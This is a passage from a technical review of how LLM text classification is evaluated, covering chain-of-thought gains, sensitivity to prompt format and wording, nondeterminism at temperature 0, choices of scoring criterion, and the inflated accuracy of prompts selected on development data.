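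The broadest evidence is in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which compiles 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

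Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On the MMLU exam, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning first came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the answer. They traced much of the benefit to carrying out calculations rather than planning them. Written steps let a model store an intermediate result and use it later, but deciding whether a review is positive seldom produces a useful intermediate result.

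Guo and colleagues studied classification directly. The table shows accuracy in percent for a large model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (which they also call GPT-5), and a small one, Qwen3-8B.

| Task (classes) | GPT-5.2 direct | GPT-5.2 reasoning | GPT-5.2 vote | Qwen3-8B direct | Qwen3-8B reasoning | Qwen3-8B vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
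| Question types (6) | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| Film reviews (2) | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Irony (2) | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 49.1 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| Sarcasm (2) | 82.8 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 32.1 | 58.6 | 69.5 |

Reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.2's accuracy, and voting added about a point. The reported spread over five runs of the vote is exactly zero on all five datasets, which would be surprising at a temperature of 0.9, so the voting figures may come from a single run. Guo and colleagues put the typical gain for large models at 1 to 3%, but across their five large models and five datasets, the average gain from a single chain of reasoning was 0.4 points, and accuracy rose in 13 of 25 cases. With voting, the average gain was 1.1 points. Many of the strategies they tested, including voting, used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

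Qwen3-8B's seemingly far more impressive gains on irony and sarcasm start from an odd baseline. Its direct answers on sarcasm scored 32.1%, while guessing would get about 50% on a two-class task. This suggests a strong label bias, such as calling nearly every tweet sarcastic. Much of the gain may then come from a change in how often the model gives each label, which a better cut-off might have achieved with less computation. On the same tweets, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.5% with direct answers to 56.2% with reasoning.

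Reasoning helps more when a task requires fine distinctions between many classes. Huang and Wang tested seven open models that can run with their thinking mode on or off. Without demonstrations, thinking raised F1 by an average of 4.3 points on a task with 27 emotion classes, and six of the seven models improved. The average gain was only 0.5 points on both two-class film reviews and five-class product reviews, though on the product reviews the effect ranged from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2.

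Huang and Wang read the outputs and found that reasoning sometimes led the models away from correct answers. In a clearly positive review, a model would focus on a small complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change its classification. The same focus on small cues helped with emotions, where telling "disappointment" from "sadness" requires weighing them.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a larger loss on yes-or-no questions about rules with exceptions. One question, whose expected answer is yes, asked whether "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" support the tentative conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. Among models that scored above 75% with direct answers, chain-of-thought prompting cut accuracy by an average of 11.14%. Some of those high direct scores will have been lucky,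 so selecting models by them exaggerates the drop somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain a fall of this size.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), however, found only limited evidence that too much thinking lowers accuracy in Qwen3 models, at least on its own questions.

A classification task can also contain a reasoning problem. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) examines models that judge other models' responses. On items about reasoning, only the thinking mode was right in 16.58% of cases and only the non-thinking mode in 1.72%, a net gain of nearly 15 points from thinking. On ordinary chat, both modes were right on 93.43% of items, which left little to gain. Reasoning is therefore more likely to help when a person would need to work something out to choose the label. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, GPT 5.4's mixed results with one-line descriptions showed that the prompt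 also has to supply the definitions.

### Examples for models that reason

Chain-of-thought prompting began with worked examples, but strong models no longer seem to need them on mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* shows that a scoring error had made the examples look more useful than they were. The usual evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer, while zero-shot prompts told the model to put the answer inside a special box. Correcting the parser removed the examples' apparent advantage in most comparisons. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5 72B, so the model can't have relied much on their content. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained from worked examples.

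All of those tests used problems from GSM8K and MATH, so they cover only mathematics. The training data contains many examples of how to solve school mathematics problems, but it probably doesn't show how a particular team of annotators treats conditional offers. A worked example may therefore be valuable for showing the annotators' convention, even if it is useless for mathematics.

Examples can change which items a model gets wrong even when they leave accuracy unchanged. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight. Only 91 problems appeared in both sets of errors.

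The 2026 results are mixed on whether examples help reasoning models. Huang and Wang found that examples raised the F1 of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, from 78.0 to 99.3 on film reviews, from 78.3 to 91.4 on five-class product reviews, and from 42.8 to 46.0 on the 27 emotions. Each higher figure is the best of seven settings, from 0 to 50 examples, so it can't fall below the zero-shot score. This selection exaggerates the benefit of examples, but it can't account for gains of 13 and 21 points. On film reviews, the examples probably corrected some misunderstanding of the task or the output, since a strong model should score above 78.0 on such an easy task.

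Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, found the opposite with a newer version of the same model. They described football shoot-outs under altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked who had won. DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98%, depending on the rules, with three solved examples in the prompt. The two conditions don't match exactly, because the few-shot questions came from the half that models had found harder. But difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, since DeepSeek-R1-0528 had made no zero-shot errors. The prompt already gave the complete rules, so the examples weren't needed to explain them.

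The form of the examples may also matter. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, reports that three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but raised them for most models on question answering and summarisation. The examples showed only answers, and the researchers suspect that the models copied this format and skipped the reasoning. That risk should be smaller for models trained to reason before they write the visible answer. DeepSeek-R1's gains on sentiment, for instance, came from examples with only labels and empty explanations.

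The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of base models in which longer worked examples generally improved mathematics scores. For harder problems, the developers dropped the examples because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons. Two competing models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse with this zero-shot format, and the developers considered it less informative for those two models.

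Thinking doesn't always help when a prompt contains examples. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking turned off when the prompt held one example. For Gemma 4 31B, the two modes gave essentially the same results on four tasks it already did almost perfectly. Neither this benchmark nor the football test involves labels that depend on human judgement, so Huang and Wang's sentiment results are closer to ordinary text classification. Four runs on a development set, with and without examples and with and without reasoning, can settle the question for a particular task.

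### Why identical calls can give different labels

Commercial services often return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, when a model should always return the same one. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of additions. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), changing batch sizes are the main reason that identical calls give different results.

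A difference this small usually has no effect. But if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks highest, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. A long chain of reasoning has many more near-ties than a one-word label.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed, to measure how often answers changed. With few-shot prompts, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the items in a navigation task, 95.2% in a task about humorous names, 66.7% in accounting and 50.0% in college mathematics. Answers were less stable when outputs were longer. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware, without the usual speed optimisations, its results were identical every time.

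Agreement across ten runs is a strict test. If a model gives its usual answer to an item 95% of the time, all ten runs will agree only about 60% of the time. The 50.0% for college mathematics therefore doesn't mean that half the answers change from one run to the next.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google describes its models' outputs as "mostly" deterministic, OpenAI recommends setting a seed to reduce variation, and Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check consistency. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has no temperature setting, but that its success rate was close to 96% in each of three identical few-shot runs.

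Overall accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change, because items that become wrong cancel out items that become right. This may not matter to a researcher who only needs an accuracy figure, but it matters to someone who uses the labels one by one, such as a moderator who removes posts.

### One set of answers, several scores

Repeated runs also force a decision about what counts as correct. Suppose a model labels four reviews 100 times each and gets them right in 100, 95, 60 and 30 runs. These outputs support at least four scores:

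| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on average | 71% |
| Right in most runs | 75% |
| Right in every run | 25% |
| Right at least once | 100% |

The average accuracy across runs is the accuracy to expect from a single call. Counting an item as correct if it is right in most runs estimates the accuracy of a two-class classifier that votes over many samples. Requiring it to be right in every run suits uses where even rare errors are unacceptable.

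Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompting Science Report 1* how far such scores can diverge. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult four-option science questions and ran each question 100 times at temperature 0. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right in at least 51 runs on about 47% of the questions, in at least 90 runs on about 36%, and in all 100 on about 30%. These percentages are the reported margins over guessing plus the 25% guessing rate. The paper does not report average accuracy across all runs, which could be anywhere from about 41% to 72% given these figures.

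Their claim that GPT-4o's 30% is not significantly better than random guessing rests on a misleading comparison. The 25% baseline fits only a guesser who picks one answer and repeats it. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

The choice of criterion also affects how useful an instruction in the prompt appears. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction on how to format the answer, the share of questions GPT-4o got right in every run fell by 8.6 points, while the share it got right in most runs fell by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without much changing the model's usual answers.

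"Right at least once" is the most flattering score, and researchers usually call it pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a two-class task, a coin flip is correct with probability p = 0.5, so the chance that at least one flip is correct is 96.9% for five flips and 99.9% for ten. These scores don't reflect any ability to classify the texts, because they come from checking every attempt against the known label and keeping a correct one. In real use, the label is not known.

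Atil and colleagues' results show the size of the effect in GPT-4o. Its median accuracy on college mathematics over ten runs was 69.0%. Counting a question as correct if any run got it right gives 88.0%, while requiring every run to be right gives 44.0%. A deployed classifier could reach 88.0% only with a way to pick out a correct run for each question.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure when there is an easy way to check which attempt is correct, as when a programmer runs tests on ten versions of a program. The AliceAI developers use it for base models on hard problems, because such models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples. Text classification normally has no such check. A second model could choose among the attempts, but then the two models together form the classifier, and its accuracy is the share of items for which their final label is correct.

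## How much wording and format matter

Prompt sensitivity is the change in results when someone alters a prompt without changing the task, for example by writing "Category:" instead of "Label:". Running one prompt many times shows how steady a model's answers are under that prompt, but not whether another evaluator who worded it differently would get the same score. Studies from 2021 to 2025 often found very large sensitivity, sometimes to a single punctuation mark. But papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute much of the effect to the way researchers read the answers, or to prompts that barely explained the task.

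### Which changes leave the task the same

A researcher can alter a prompt in many ways, and only some of them leave the task untouched:

| Change | Example | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Review: … Label: …" becomes "REVIEW - … LABEL - …" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Classify the sentiment" becomes "Decide whether the tone is positive or negative" | Usually |
| Label wording | "Negative" becomes "Bad" | Only if the new word covers the same items |
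| Option order | "negative or positive" becomes "positive or negative" | Yes |
| Definition | The prompt now says that conditional offers count as promises | No |

Layout is the easiest of these to control. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for it. Each field of a template has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so they may differ only in capitals, punctuation, spacing and numbering style. "Passage: …" and "PASSAGE - …" are equivalent, but "Text: …" is not equivalent to either because its descriptor differs.

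Label wording is much harder to control. The news dataset AG News has a class for science and technology. If a prompt calls this class "technology", a story about a newly found fossil has no obvious label. A drop in accuracy would then reflect a poorer description of the task, so calling it sensitivity to wording would be misleading.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

Suppose a model labels the same ten reviews as positive or negative twice, each time with a different prompt. It gets reviews 1 to 8 right with the first prompt and reviews 3 to 10 right with the second. Its accuracy is 80% both times, even though four of the ten labels changed, so comparing accuracy alone would not show that the model is sensitive to the prompt.

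For averages, Sclar and colleagues use the spread:

spread = max A(p) − min A(p)

where A(p) is the accuracy with prompt p. Other researchers report the standard deviation of A(p). The spread tends to grow with the number of prompts. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 prompts and 5.8 for 320, so spreads from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

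Someone who compares models cares more about whether their ranking stays the same. If one prompt lowers every model by ten points, the spread is large but the ranking doesn't change. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the results of two prompts:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two prompts. With four models, swapping two adjacent models gives 0.8 and reversing the whole order gives −1.

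Agreement on individual items is the share of items that get the same result under every prompt. Researchers report it least often.

### The case for high sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues tested two families of open models, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they sampled ten equivalent prompt formats and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points. The largest was about 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, and later papers usually quote this figure.

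One of their examples comes from a task that sorts short passages into four types of stereotype. The two formats differ by two colons:

```
passage:{text}          passage {text}
 answer:{label}          answer {label}
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%, so 4.3% is too low to come from guessing. More likely, the colons made the model favour a label that was rare in the data, which would be label bias.

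A wider search, over 320 formats with one demonstration, found larger spreads. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Testing 320 formats on 2,500 items would normally take 800,000 model calls. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that tests each format on a few items at a time and uses most of its calls on the formats with the best or worst results so far. It came within 2 points of the true spread with about 5% of the calls.

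Good formats were also hard to find by gradual improvement. When Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a format and then another, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would by chance.

The choice of format could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

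Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, asked whether a template that suits one model also suits others. They ranked 30 templates for each of 19 base models on four classification datasets, and compared the ten best templates for each pair of models:

overlap = templates in both top tens / templates in at least one top ten

Two random lists of templates would overlap by about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models had an overlap above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Models from the same family often disagreed too. The best templates also depended on how the evaluator turned probabilities into a label, with average overlaps of 0.23 to 0.54 between scoring methods. An evaluator who tunes a template on one model and then uses it to compare several will therefore tend to favour that model.

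In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table shows the spread in points for four instruction-tuned models on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

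| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. The effect varies a great deal between tests. On ARC-Challenge, the separator had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

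GPT-4o had an even larger spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points, mostly because of two separators. It scored 33.0% with a question mark, 48.9% with a colon, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared label-probability scoring with scoring by a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each written reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer.

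On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates under label-probability scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28 with this scoring and 0.005 with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 and mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This suggests that older models were already stable before newer training methods.

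The templates show why probabilities did so badly. Five of the 12 require a reply that begins with words other than the chosen option, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the first-token probabilities of the letters A to D mean little. Four others number the options from 1 to 4 instead of using letters. Guessing on four-option questions would give an accuracy of 0.25.

But when Hua and colleagues switched from probabilities to written answers, they also gave those answers to a judge. They didn't test a simple parser on the written multiple-choice answers, so it isn't clear that the judge was needed. Their results on mathematics problems suggest that it may not have been, because a careful parser that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

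In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern, with written answers more sensitive to format than label probabilities for all eight open models they tested. The tests covered 52 tasks, with two demonstrations in every prompt, and a written answer had to match the correct one exactly. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities.

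The two results are consistent if accuracy depends on whether the scoring method suits the prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues' demonstrations showed the model that a bare label comes next, and label-probability scoring measures the probability of each label in that position. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong whenever the model adds a few words to it. Hua and colleagues' templates often asked for a sentence, which can be scored by a judge but not by comparing first-token probabilities.

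A scoring method poorly suited to chat models may also explain part of the separator results. Su and colleagues put the demonstrations and the question in the user's message, and apparently scored the open models by the probability of each letter at the start of the reply, where a chat model may instead write "The answer is". They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of instructions. Across all 30 separators, it then scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU, a spread of 1.2 points, while the untuned Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 52.0%. This shows that the separator can have almost no effect on accuracy even in a small model, although Su and colleagues present the experiment as a failure because varying the separators during training gave no extra benefit. They don't report the 3B model's scores before fine-tuning, so the effect of the fine-tuning itself is unknown.

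GPT-4o had to be scored on its written answers, and the first parser used to read them failed. The replacement pattern would still miss a letter in bold type, which chat models often use for a final answer. Some of the 45.6-point spread could therefore come from answers the parser missed, though the paper doesn't report how many there were.

Some of the sensitivity remains even with better scoring. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, using the judge raised the average rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable.

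Agreement on individual questions was lower still. Human annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark as right or wrong. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 80% on OpenbookQA (another science test) and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that templates matter little, but the template changed the verdict on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions. Requiring all 12 templates to agree is a strict test, as is requiring repeated runs to agree. But the test counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so the answers must have varied at least as much as the verdicts.

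### Are vague prompts to blame?

Pecher and colleagues blame underspecified prompts for sensitivity to wording. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels. On multiple-choice questions, results varied by an average of 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the instruction prompts. Mean accuracy was only about 3% higher with the instruction prompts, so clear instructions mainly improved the worst-performing prompts.

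Different answers to some of the minimal prompts arguably don't count as prompt sensitivity, because the prompts don't pose the same task. One follows a film review with "All in all, the film was" and another with "Considering the details provided, my emotional reaction is". The natural completion of the first is a verdict on the film, while the second calls for a feeling, such as the sadness a good tragedy might produce.

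The comparison on multiple-choice questions is not quite fair, though. All ten instruction prompts end with "Answer:", while only two of the ten minimal prompts do. The others end with phrases such as "Everything points to", or with nothing after the question. Label-probability scoring uses the probabilities of the token right after the ending, so the ending should have a strong influence. The instruction prompts may have given steadier results partly because they all ended the same way. Adding the same instruction to ten prompts with different endings would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the ending.

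The results for ordinary text classification are also less clear. In the label-probability test, instruction prompts did worse than minimal ones for every model on AG News. On all three text classification datasets, instruction prompts sometimes did worse for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, and their results sometimes varied more. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models can't handle longer instructions, or that some models had seen the data in training. The label names may have contributed on AG News, since the instruction prompts list "technology" as the only label for science and technology stories. Instructions had a clearer advantage in the generated-answer test.

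Vague prompts can't explain all of the results above, because Sclar and colleagues included the task's instruction in every prompt and still found large spreads. Vagueness could explain more of Voronov and colleagues' results. Their templates had frames such as "input: …" and "It was …" but no instruction, so the model had to work out the task from two or four demonstrations.

### Signs of sensitivity inside the models

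Pecher and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to prompts comes only from scoring or also from the model's internal processing. They trained a separate small classifier to predict the correct label from the activity in each layer of the model. On film reviews and news items, this classifier did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions, so the information was present in the model even when the output didn't show it. On multiple-choice questions, it was about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, and its accuracy varied more between them. In those cases, the minimal prompts had affected the processing itself, which a better parser could not fully correct.

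Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a mathematical reason in models with up to 4 billion parameters. They compared the internal states h₀ and h₁ that two prompts with the same meaning produce. If g is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the internal state, then approximately

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two states grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Image classifiers, by contrast, often bring similar inputs closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that nothing in these language models forces them to give the same answer to two paraphrases.

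The formula explains why sensitivity is possible but not how large it is, because it gives only an upper limit on the change. It is also reliable only when the two states are close, and the main finding is that they move far apart. In a separate result that is easier to interpret, the template usually influenced the model's raw output scores more than the question did, across 12 templates and 500 questions per dataset. This doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers, since a template can shift the scores of all the options together without changing their order.

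### Comparing the remedies

In Pecher and colleagues' experiments, adding examples worked most consistently. Two demonstrations per class raised accuracy and reduced variation for both kinds of prompt, especially in instruction-tuned models. Examples make up for much of what a vague prompt leaves out, but they aren't always enough. With five demonstrations, a quarter of Sclar and colleagues' tasks still had a spread of at least 31 points for LLaMA-2-70B. In Su and colleagues' test on banking requests, which used labels such as "class_00" in place of meaningful names, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. This is partly a problem of clarity, because a space makes it hard to see where one example ends and the next begins.

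Where probabilities are available, calibration works nearly as well as adding examples. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, calibrating with an empty input scored between 1.5 points higher and 8 points lower than adding examples. Combining the two helped little more, presumably because both correct the same bias. Seleznyov and colleagues tested batch calibration on prompts that already had two demonstrations. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six of them, with almost no extra computation. When they made one class 90% of the data, however, batch calibration ranked below the uncorrected prompt.

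Template ensembles accept that some templates are bad and average over several. Voronov and colleagues run each item through N templates and choose the label with the highest average probability:

ŷ = the label y with the largest (1/N) Σₙ pₙ(y)

where pₙ(y) is the probability of label y with template n. Four or five templates were usually enough. On film reviews with two demonstrations, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% with single templates, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 95% with ensembles of five, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Falcon 40B went from 79% to 93%. The cost is five model calls per item instead of one.

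The same method worked less well for Seleznyov and colleagues. Ensembles significantly reduced the spread for four of their eight models but lowered average accuracy, because one bad template could spoil the result. If four templates give the correct label of a two-class item a probability of 0.60 and a fifth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.48, so the ensemble picks the wrong label even though four of the five templates are right. A majority vote would pick the correct one. Seleznyov and colleagues used such a vote for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong models of early 2025, and it reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, by at least 44% in nine of them. Voronov and colleagues had found that voting worked poorly with many classes, probably because five votes spread over 14 labels often produce no clear winner.

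Voting over templates can correct errors that voting over samples can't. If one template biases the model toward "Negative", that bias affects every sample from it, but other templates may not have the same effect. Neither kind of vote will correct an error that all the templates share, such as a missing definition.

Su and colleagues recommend a simpler fix, which is to tell the model which character separates the examples. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. They describe this as better robustness, but a higher average doesn't always mean less variation. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread across separators grew from 29 to 46 points, because scores rose far more with some separators than with others.

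Training models to ignore the format has been disappointing. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on varied formats, which raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread for only one of the eight models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets with several templates each, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Using only one template in each training batch worked most reliably, and raised Llama 3.2 1B's score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. Two more elaborate methods, which reward the model for treating paraphrases alike, rarely did better, because what the models learned didn't carry over to new tasks.

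Even after the best of this training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40 to 57% of performance. That figure probably overstates the problem for a classifier. The main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's output in the same order, so a correct answer in different words scores lower. Templates for the same dataset also sometimes expected different label words, and some labels are easier to produce than others.

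### What remains in capable models

The largest effects of wording and format come from small or old models, prompts without instructions, or scoring that didn't suit the prompt. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, layout hardly mattered when GPT 5.4 had a full codebook. If an evaluator uses a strong instruction-tuned model, states the task and the labels, and checks that the parser reads every answer, changes in wording and format should move average accuracy by a few points at most on many tasks.

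Some tasks will still be exceptions. Seleznyov and colleagues found that changing the format moved the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 by as much as 8 to 10 points on some of the tasks they selected. Little comparable evidence exists for the strongest models of late 2026, and a search over hundreds of formats, like the one Sclar and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5, might reveal larger gaps.

Option order is a harder problem, because a list has to put one option first however clear the instructions are. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports notable sensitivity to order in both GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five benchmarks. Moving the correct answer can distort such tests, since a model that prefers the last option scores higher when the correct answer is last. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting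 the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) avoids this by keeping the correct answer in position D and swapping only the first two wrong options. The swap still changed the models' answers, and accuracy differed more between the two orders for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4.

Wording and format affect newer models less than older ones, but the effect is still measurable. In the 2026 film-review test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reversing the numbering of the rating scale changed more of GPT-5.4's answers than repeating the prompt did. With two or three classes, an evaluator can run the prompt with the labels in more than one order and have a person check the items whose label changes.

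## Choosing the best prompt and overstating its accuracy

Small changes to a prompt can move accuracy by several points, so evaluators often try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. They compare the prompts on labelled items that never appear in the final prompt, and the chosen prompt usually scores higher on those items than it would on new ones.

### How many labels a five-shot score uses

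*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) separated two setups that earlier papers had both called few-shot. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few given examples for everything, including choosing the prompt. In tuned few-shot learning, the researcher picks the prompt or other settings by their accuracy on a larger set of labelled items.

Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, puts the same five demonstrations in each, and tests them on another 300 labelled reviews. The best prompt contains five examples, but the researcher needed 305 labels to find it. Someone with only five labelled reviews couldn't have known which of the ten templates to use.

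Perez and colleagues count the original GPT-3 results as tuned few-shot, because Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples on validation data. Even a zero-shot score can depend on labelled data. OpenAI tuned the prompts and label names for CLIP, its image classification model, on the ImageNet training set, which has 1.28 million labelled pictures. It reported a 5% gain in accuracy from the prompts alone.

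### Choosing a prompt with only five labels

Perez and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a prompt without extra labels. Given five labeled examples, cross-validation puts four in the prompt, measures the probability of the correct answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. Minimum description length takes the examples in order and measures the probability of each correct answer given only the examples before it. Both methods pick the prompt that makes the correct answers most probable overall.

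The main experiment tested fact retrieval rather than classification. Nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, completed statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. The chosen prompts scored an average of 5 to 7 points below the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

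Cross-validation was also an unreliable way to choose a prompt. For most of the models, the prompt it chose beat an average one only about 56% of the time. For the largest GPT-3, it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. About one time in 20, its choice for that model did 40% worse than average. Using 40 examples instead of five didn't clearly help with the smaller models, and Perez and colleagues didn't test this on the largest one.

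They also ran three classification tasks, with only three or four prompts for each, and found a similar pattern. In one of them, CommitmentBank, the model must decide whether a passage supports or contradicts a statement. The chance that cross-validation chose a better prompt than average for this task ranged from 1% to 83%, depending on the model.

These models are old. Clear prompts differ less in accuracy with newer models, so choosing a bad one should now lower accuracy less. But five labelled examples are still too few to tell a prompt that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

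### Why the winner looks too good

A larger development set makes the choice more reliable, but the winning prompt's score on that set is still biased upward. Suppose a researcher scores 20 prompts on 100 items each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so most scores fall between 72% and 88%. If the prompts make their errors independently, the highest score will be about 87.5% on average, 7.5 points above the winning prompt's true accuracy.

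In general, for equally good prompts,

overstatement ≈ c × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between the prompts' results. The factor c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of prompts. It is 1.54 for 10 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives these results:

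| Prompts | Items | Correlation | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

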